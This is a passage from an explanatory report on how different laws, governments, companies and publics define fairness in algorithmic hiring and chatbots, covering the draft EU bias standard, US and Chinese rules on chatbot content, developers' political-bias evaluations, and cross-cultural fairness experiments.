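Fixing the measure in advance should also make it harder for a company to defend its score with a measure on which it performs well, as the maker of COMPAS did. But a company could run private tests first and then write a bias profile that fits the results. Napolitano also mentions no upper limit on the tolerances, so a provider might allow a gap of 20 points if it could find a justification.

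The draft standard requires providers to test their data and their system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the warehouse tools, the output is the shortlist and the outcome is who gets the job. If managers regularly passed over the women on the shortlist, the required tests would not detect it.

The Act allows providers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the bias standard, said in June 2025 that the group was not standardising this permission. One reason was that the committee lacked the knowledge to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a standard. A cautious provider may therefore test for bias by sex and age, which employers often record, but not by ethnic origin.

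The official summary of the draft, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. But companies do not always regard unequal results as unwanted. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that this was discrimination. Napolitano recounts that Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithm only directed each advert to the people most interested in it, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

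A provider could not avoid its duty under the AI Act by calling such a pattern intentional, because that duty covers any bias that leads to unlawful discrimination. The standard's wording matters more where the law is unclear, because a company could then specify its system so that the tests leave out a contested bias.

### Who writes the standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies nominate its experts. Davenport invited people in his slides to seek nomination or send him suggestions, and he wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading on measures of bias. Someone with the right expertise and enough time could evidently have influenced the standard. Less reassuringly, the committee was still looking for help with the standard's central question in June 2025.

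Critics say that industry dominates the work. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the committees "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". The Commission responds by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 people eligible took part in the survey. If just over half of those who replied came from outside industry, that is about 74 people, or 38% of the whole committee, so the survey does not establish which side has the majority. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with clients in the industry, and a head count does not show who does most of the drafting.

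Outsiders cannot tell from the membership list who the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body nominated each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent.

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in standard-setting, and the Commission helps to pay for it:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in the AI committee |
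|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These grants cover standards for every kind of product, so only part of the money goes to work on AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of these groups' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of participating. Other groups are also active, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had earlier reported that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil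 society. These experts named the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry.

Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but only the national standards bodies vote on it. The draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, which the committee then had to work through. Comments may have less effect when a draft succeeds. Under an emergency measure to speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case they leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A trade union that objected to the bias standard's loose tolerances might have to wait for a revision while companies already relied on the text.

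### Reasons for delegating the choice, and reasons against

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that the companies that will use the standards should help to write them. A better reason for letting providers choose the measure is that the right one depends on the use. Requiring equal selection rates everywhere would make little sense for a system that detects tumours, since a disease can be more common in one group than in another. Amsterdam's handbook recommended different measures for systems that help people and systems that punish them, and the English jurors wanted different explanations from hospitals and employers. A legislature could hardly list the right measure for every use, and it would be slow to correct its mistakes.

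The Commission also keeps some control. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and it reviews each standard before giving it legal force. For example, it refused to accept an existing international standard on AI management whose concept of risk differed from the Act's. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a harmonised standard after publication. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead.

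However, the Commission reviews a standard mainly to see whether it fits the law. Since the Act does not specify which measure of fairness to prefer, the Commission has no legal text to check that choice against. But under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Whether prEN 18283 meets that condition depends on how demanding the justification has to be. If "qualified people deserve the same chance" is enough, a provider can justify almost any common measure of fairness in a sentence.

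Opponents of delegation say that private bodies should not make decisions about values. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that either the Act or its standards would answer the hard legal and political questions the Act raises. On bias, though, the committee has left much of the decision to each company. A stricter standard would shift power from companies to the committee. Someone who objects to both would want legislators or a public authority to set at least the permitted measures and maximum tolerances for each field, such as hiring or welfare. That would preserve most of the flexibility, but politicians would have to take a public position on questions they have so far avoided.

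Secrecy makes the delegation harder to defend. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to adopt rules like those for its own advisory groups. The Commission replied that a 2024 court ruling that gave the public access to finished standards does not extend to minutes and drafts, because a draft standard is not yet part of EU law. It added that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that build AI.

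That last objection does not apply to the more modest request, because a company's expert could disclose their employer and still take part. The legal argument may be correct, but it means the public gets full access only once the text is settled. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission's reviews were meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations to be more open.

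### Self-assessment and the postponed deadlines

Most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and welfare will assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before the system goes on sale. A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which should include most tools that rank job applicants.

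Self-assessment is common for ordinary products in the EU, and it works best when an authority can repeat the test. For example, an inspector can check whether a toy has small parts that might choke a child. An inspector who repeated the second company's test would also get a gap of 2 points, but would still have to decide whether the company should have used the first company's measure. Under the standard, authorities are therefore well able to check a company's arithmetic but much less able to challenge its choice of measure.

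The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The earlier date applies to hiring tools and to the checks that some deployers must make on how a system affects fundamental rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The delay gives the committee time to finish the bias standard, but for more than another year providers will have no duty under the Act to examine their hiring tools for bias.

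### What a rejected applicant can find out

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

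Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR's right, which the Court of Justice upheld in the credit-score cases, applies only to automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions a manager makes after reading a tool's ranking. A woman rejected for the warehouse job could ask the employer what part the tool played. She might learn that it ranked her 90th out of 200, that the manager interviewed only the top 40, and that a two-year career break had lowered her score.

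She would not learn that the tool's maker had considered equal selection rates and chosen another measure. As Napolitano points out, people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider has adopted, what biases it found or how large a gap it considers acceptable. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public. Publishing just the measure, the tolerance and the test result would reveal little about how the tool works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

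An equality body can demand documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and could compare the two companies' profiles. Equinet's guide to such investigations, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), covers difficulties including missing data and fairness measures that do not match legal definitions of discrimination. An equality body also needs a reason to open a case. In the Facebook case, Global Witness supplied one by placing adverts and counting who saw them, but a rejected applicant sees only her own result.

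## Chatbots used worldwide: governments, companies and the public define fairness

A company that follows the EU's draft standard on bias knows roughly who its hiring tool will assess and for what kind of job, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot knows neither. The same model may help a landlord in Houston choose a tenant, a pupil in Nairobi write about colonial rule and a voter in Paris compare party programmes. Measures such as equal selection rates apply to the landlord's choice, because only one applicant can get the flat. They don't help the voter, who wants an even-handed answer, or the people in the pupil's essay, who may object to how the chatbot portrays them.

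Portraying people accurately is also harder for a worldwide product. Suppose users ask an image program for 100 pictures of a doctor. Women make up about a quarter of doctors in Japan and about three quarters in Latvia, so 50 pictures of women would be inaccurate in both countries. A developer might still prefer 50, so that neither sex looks out of place in the profession.

### The American order on neutral models

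In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

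The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. It cites an image program that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, and few people would defend those pictures as historically accurate. But its definition of DEI also covers unconscious bias and systemic racism, the extent of which researchers study. If a model's answers included evidence of racial bias in hiring, the model could meet the order's first condition and still look ideological to an official who took the definition literally. The order's idea of neutrality therefore favors one side of an American political dispute.

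Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the guidance from the White House budget office, tells them to request at least four things from a vendor:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

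For a sensitive use, such as a chatbot that answers the public, an agency can ask the vendor for more information. This may include the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If the vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

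Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves, a weakness it shares with the EU's draft standard.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, but the June draft required them to ensure it (Jenner & Block, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*). The final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Since 19 October, contractors have had to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. The government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

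Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse than the drafts. Both points are reasonable. The clause demands less of contractors, but a vendor that cannot tell what counts as ideological may avoid saying anything an official might object to.

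Other buyers may use different wording. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department can adapt them to the risk of a purchase.

The order covers only federal purchases, although a developer that trains one model for everybody could let the government's preferences affect what the public gets. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, found that all except Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had changed little in response to politics in Washington.

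The order gives the public little information directly, because vendors submit their documents to the agency. But it gives vendors a reason to publish their system prompts, specifications or test results, because disclosing these can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments.

### China's content rules

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including chatbots, to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, equality and harmony. They must not incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age. China's concept of fairness thus partly overlaps with that in American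 and European law, but it requires answers on politics to stay within limits set by the state.

A chatbot asked whether Taiwan is part of China might answer that Beijing claims the island, that Taiwan has its own elected government, and that most countries do not formally recognise it as a state. An American official could accept this answer as neutral, but a Chinese regulator would probably object that it treats national unity as an open question.

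In China, providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must assess their own models and file the results with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the method. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, the standard lists 31 kinds of risk and requires at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords.

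An earlier version, National Technical Committee 260's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, set numerical pass marks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable. The provider also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider could not pass by making the model refuse every question about China.

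The American guidance has no comparable pass mark, so Chinese providers know more precisely what they must achieve, though this does not make the standard politically neutral. Users learn little about the standard because the assessment goes to the authorities. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content, so readers can learn that a machine wrote an answer but not which answers the rules excluded.

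### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure political balance

Two American developers published their own definitions of political balance in late 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its definition as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", though the company had reported on political bias since February of that year.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to describe each side's views in words that side would accept. The company trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

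To measure even-handedness, Anthropic sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican equivalent. Another model grades the two answers as a pair. If the first essay has three detailed paragraphs and the second has a few bullet points, the pair gets a low score. The grader also records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the model refused. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

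| Model (late 2025) | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 scored 30 points lower than Grok 4 on even-handedness, though it mentioned opposing views almost as often. A model can do well on even-handedness by writing a one-sided essay for each party, or do well on mentioning opposing views by adding a "however" to every answer.

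One of Anthropic's own models did the grading. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The AI graders are consistent, but they could both miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a disagreement about the definition of even-handedness, in which GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

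OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a grader to check whether an answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without a good reason. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Emotional wording produced the most bias, and strongly liberal wording had a larger effect than strongly conservative wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models improved on earlier ones by about 30%.

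OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. As in Amsterdam, the denominator matters, because most questions to a chatbot are about recipes, homework or computer code. If 1 answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Both companies tested their models mainly on American politics in English. OpenAI reported early signs that the same types of bias appear elsewhere, but a model could show them in India and still treat Indian parties less fairly than American ones.

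These publications let outsiders examine the companies' definitions of fairness. Anthropic released its test questions and grading instructions as well as Claude's system prompt. But a user who receives a slanted answer still isn't told why the model gave it. Businesses that build products on Claude can set it to reflect their own views, so people using those products may not get the balance that Anthropic describes.

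### How the choice of test changes the result

Independent tests can give very different results. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post asked leading models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Grok and Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab promotes as conservative, also leaned left more often than right.

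A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports a replication with two of the models. The newspaper's instructions produced similar results, and the post then describes removing the restrictions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
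| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because a 30-word answer has little room for two sides. But the replication does not show that the models are unbiased, since an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When AI graders looked for any preference at all, they found that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

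The last row of the table depends on a political judgement. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini, which gave both sides, was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. A cut-off based on opinion polls avoids giving every extreme idea equal time, but the list of questions treated as having two reasonable sides then depends on current American opinion. Polls in Brazil would produce a different list, and American polls might too in ten years.

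### One question, several verdicts

In the newspaper's test, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids it. Suppose a user asks whether countries should have the death penalty, and consider two possible answers:

- **Answer A:** No. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and nobody can reverse an execution.
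- **Answer B:** Supporters consider it the just punishment for the worst murders. Opponents reply that courts sometimes convict innocent people and that nobody can reverse an execution.

| Definition of a fair answer | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's test: give both sides | Fails | Passes |
| OpenAI's test: no political opinions of its own, no one-sided coverage | Fails | Passes |
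| The US order: no hidden judgment that the developer put in on purpose | Passes, if the opinion came from the training data by accident | Passes |
| A European view that treats abolition as a settled human right | Passes | Fails, because it presents a rights violation as a matter of opinion |

Anthropic's main measure would compare the quality of two essays from a model, one supporting the death penalty and one opposing it, so it cannot judge either answer alone. A model that gave answer A to a direct question could still write two equally good essays.

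A developer could have a chatbot give one answer about the death penalty in Europe and another in Texas, but Europeans who support it and Texans who oppose it would each get the answer their government prefers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that users should be able to personalise ChatGPT, since "neutral" means different things to different people. Personalisation respects individual differences within a country, but people could then hear mostly what they already believe.

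### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trained Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Further training then rewards answers that fit the list better. Company staff wrote the original list, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, tried letting the public write the principles.

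The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups based on how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported.

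Polis does this by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. If 70% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If everyone in one group agrees and 40% of the other does, the score is 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40. With groups of equal size, both statements have 70% support overall, but the first ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it. Other ways of counting could produce a different list.

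The researchers estimated that the public's constitution shared about half its ideas and values with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on the needs of people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it listed things to avoid. Participants split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither view was included. A statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI had too little support to be included. Two years later the federal government called DEI a dogma, so the American participants and their government had answered a similar question differently.

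Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes in all nine categories, which included age, race and disability. Both models' answers reflected similar American political views when compared with opinion polls.

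The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles written by the public without making it worse, but weaker evidence of what the public wants. The organisers screened participants for some familiarity with AI, removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest in a form the training method could use. People outside the United States had no vote on a product that many of them would use. Anthropic published the constitution and the voting data, so outsiders could check these choices. It did not replace its own principles with the public's, but in 2024 it adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

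Later evidence also suggests that the public wants balance. Schaul reports that when researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed AI answers to about 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that agreed with their own party.

### OpenAI's consultation in 19 countries

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. The company checked these rankings against its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Judging finished answers let participants react to concrete cases instead of vague ideals, but it made it hard for them to propose a principle that none of the answers reflected.

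OpenAI found that the people it surveyed broadly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, it drafted changes, adopted some as clarifications, and postponed or rejected others. Participants were more willing than the company to let a model write political messages tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused to allow this because of the risk of mass political targeting. That is a defensible reason to overrule a survey, since the people who receive such messages bear the risk, but the refusal also shows that the consultation was advisory.

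The Collective Intelligence Project has since started Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI, each with roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. The surveys reach more of the people who use chatbots, but developers can ignore the results.

### Whose views the models reflect

Researchers often test whether a model reflects one country's views by giving it questions from international opinion surveys. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with a statement, and a model agrees in 55% of its answers. The model is 5 points from the first country and 25 from the second. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a more elaborate version of this comparison and found that their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer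 to the views of that language's speakers.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures rather than answer survey questions. They prompted the models in the six official languages of the UN and measured how favourable each description was. The results varied with the language of the question and where the developer was based. A person who asks in Arabic may therefore get a different judgement of the same politician from someone asking the same model in English.

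A developer's home country only partly explains the views its chatbot expresses. DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty although China uses it, and the model leaned left by American standards almost as often as OpenAI's did. One likely reason is that models everywhere learn from much of the same text, which Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says tends to reflect the values of rich Western democracies.

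Whether an answer counts as left- or right-leaning also depends on the country used for comparison. OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care, in which the government pays most medical bills, and the newspaper scored this as left-leaning. Conservatives in Britain and Canada commonly accept such systems, so the same answer could look biased to an American and ordinary to a Canadian. Someone in a country with a different political history might find the left–right scale unhelpful.

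National tests are therefore useful. Between February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark tested models from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral, as well as the Chinese model Qwen, among others. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports their conclusion that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Danish voters could not have learned this from the scores OpenAI and Google published.

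Survey comparisons are also less stable than their precise scores suggest. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing a question's format, but not its meaning, could shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ. In the example above, a new answer format might lower the model's agreement from 55% to 35%, making it seem closer to the second country. They also found that a model that resembles a country on some issues may not resemble it on others. The studies give good reason to doubt that any chatbot represents everyone equally, but a ranking of the countries a model resembles most should be given little weight unless it stays much the same across several versions of the same question.

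## How far the definitions differ, and whether fairness is relative

American officials, Chinese regulators and chatbot companies define a fair answer differently. People also disagreed about fairness or explanation in the six earlier cases. Comparing all these disagreements side by side shows what each was about.

| Case | Good at stake | Groups compared | Fairness measure or principle | Accepted reasons for unequal treatment | Who gets what explanation |
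|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in Amsterdam | Freedom from needless investigation | Nationality groups, men and women | Equal false positive shares | In the end none, since the city wanted certainty that the system did not discriminate | Staff saw the three main data points; applicants got a general description |
| Consumer credit | A loan | Mainly the sexes, ethnic groups and age groups | US: no intentional discrimination; EU: no unjustified unequal effects either | US: a genuine business reason; EU: a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | US applicants get the main reasons; EU applicants can learn how their data led to the result |
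| Kidneys in the US | A transplant | Patients of different ages, health, waiting times and races | Expected survival for the best kidneys, mainly waiting time for the rest | A longer expected life, or an immune system that rules out most donors | The public could study the formula and the simulations |
| English juries | A correct decision by a hospital, employer or justice system | None; jurors compared kinds of decision | Accuracy weighed against explanation | Greater accuracy could justify giving no explanation | Jurors wanted one more for job applicants and offenders than for patients |
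| Caste in India | Loans, jobs and university places | Castes and official categories | Quotas for disadvantaged categories | Past and present exclusion | People often have nowhere to ask or complain |
| EU bias standard | A place on a job shortlist, for example | Groups that the provider identifies | Any measure the provider can justify | Any gap within the provider's own tolerance | Authorities get the bias profile; applicants can ask what part the system played |
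| Chatbots | Even-handed answers and accurate portrayals | Mainly political camps | US: no hidden partisan judgments; China: the state's core values; companies: equal quality for both sides | US: the user asked for a one-sided answer | Officials get documents; the public sees what companies publish |

Principles of fairness vary at least as much with the good being distributed as with the country. The United States distributes most kidneys mainly by waiting time and loans by expected repayment, and nobody proposes swapping the two rules. Only the credit and chatbot cases allow a comparison of countries on the same good. In credit, American and European law both forbid lenders to lower an applicant's score because she is a woman, but they differ on neutral rules that lead to more women being refused. The cases are therefore better evidence that fairness depends on what people are distributing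 than that whole societies hold different ideas of it.

### Values, facts, laws and categories

The two companies that sold warehouse hiring tools chose different fairness measures because only one of them trusted past supervisors' ratings of women. If a careful review showed that the ratings were accurate, the other company would lose its reason for preferring equal selection rates. The companies might have agreed that qualified people deserve the jobs and disagreed only about whether the ratings were accurate.

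Other disagreements are about law, and a country's law is a poor guide to what its people think is fair. American credit rules stopped covering unequal effects in July 2026, even though Americans had not suddenly changed their minds about fairness and most of the public comments had opposed the change.

Other differences come from the choice of categories, as at the toy lender's Indian branch, which treated the sexes equally but not the castes. An auditor who adds caste to the categories and checks for equal selection rates will find the problem without needing an Indian conception of fairness.

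The remaining disagreements are about values. Two people can accept that Nora would gain the most years from a kidney and that Ruth has been on dialysis the longest, and still disagree about who should get it. People can also agree on what fairness requires but disagree about how much it matters. In *Beyond Fairness*, Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish (2023) argue that research on algorithms neglects other values, such as care, loyalty, authority and liberty. They ask whether a higher regard for authority or loyalty might explain Indians' enthusiasm for AI, but do not test the idea.

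People's values affect how much their factual beliefs influence their judgments of fairness. Economists distinguish three views of inequality. Meritocrats accept it when it comes from performance but not when it comes from luck, egalitarians reject it in both cases, and libertarians accept it in both. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, combined experimental games with surveys in the United States and five European countries. Believing that people earn their position strongly predicted meritocrats' views on taxes and benefits, but was a weaker predictor among egalitarians and libertarians. Evidence that the rich were lucky would therefore probably change only some people's minds about taxes.

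Judgments about AI fairness also depend on what people think causes a gap in accuracy between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, recruited largely through university mailing lists and data science groups, about a system that detects cancer in two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the gap. They preferred equal accuracy when they had no sign that the races differed, but tended to think it fairer to preserve a difference when they could see one.

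That result is hard to interpret, because the system that is 88% accurate for both races is at least as accurate for everybody as the one with the gap. People who preferred the gap may have doubted that the better system was possible. Tong and colleagues also describe the effect of uneven training data inconsistently, linking it to more acceptance of a gap in their abstract and to less in their introduction.

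### Sixty countries and one bonus

An experiment can isolate values by telling everyone the same facts, as Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) did in *Fairness Across the World* with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes the design. Two people did a job, and one was due to receive six dollars and the other nothing. A participant with no stake in the money then decided whether to redistribute it. Some participants learned that luck had determined who got the money, and others that the person getting it had done the job better. For a third group, sharing the money equally would reduce the total from six dollars to four.

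Across the world, people accepted much more inequality when it reflected performance, and the source of the inequality mattered more to them than the cost of sharing. People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. Norwegians usually split a lucky winner's money, while Chinese participants redistributed it much less often. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

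This is the best evidence that societies differ in their values, though participants may not all have understood the facts in the same way. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything happens for a reason. A participant who thinks the winner was meant to have the money is judging a different situation from one who thinks the winner was chosen by chance. Views also varied within countries. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but many countries had substantial numbers of egalitarians and libertarians. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, add that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country.

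### Children who refuse sweets

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) studied how views of fairness develop, using 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. An experimenter divided small food treats between two children, and one of them could accept or refuse the division. If that child refused, neither got anything. In some rounds, each child was offered one treat. In the unequal rounds, some of the deciding children were offered one treat while the other child was offered four, and others were offered four while the other child was offered one.

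In all seven places, children gave up their own treat to stop the other child from getting more. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Only older children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get more than the other child. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Uganda resembled the two rich countries.

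The behaviour that all seven groups shared may not be motivated by fairness. A child who refuses one treat because another child would get four leaves both with nothing, and may be acting out of spite or rivalry. Children who have no share in the division provide better evidence of a common concern for fairness. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested 535 children in six countries and found that children in all six acted against unfair sharing, in some places giving up their own rewards to do so.

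Each "society" in these studies is a small sample from one or a few communities. In the 2015 study, children from Boston represented the United States and a village of about 500 people represented Mexico. Guerra (2025) used the same game with two groups of Argentine children. Those from middle-income families began objecting to getting less at an earlier age than those from poor families, and objected more strongly. A researcher who had studied only one of the groups might have taken its behaviour as typical of Argentine children.

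### Bargaining and everyday life

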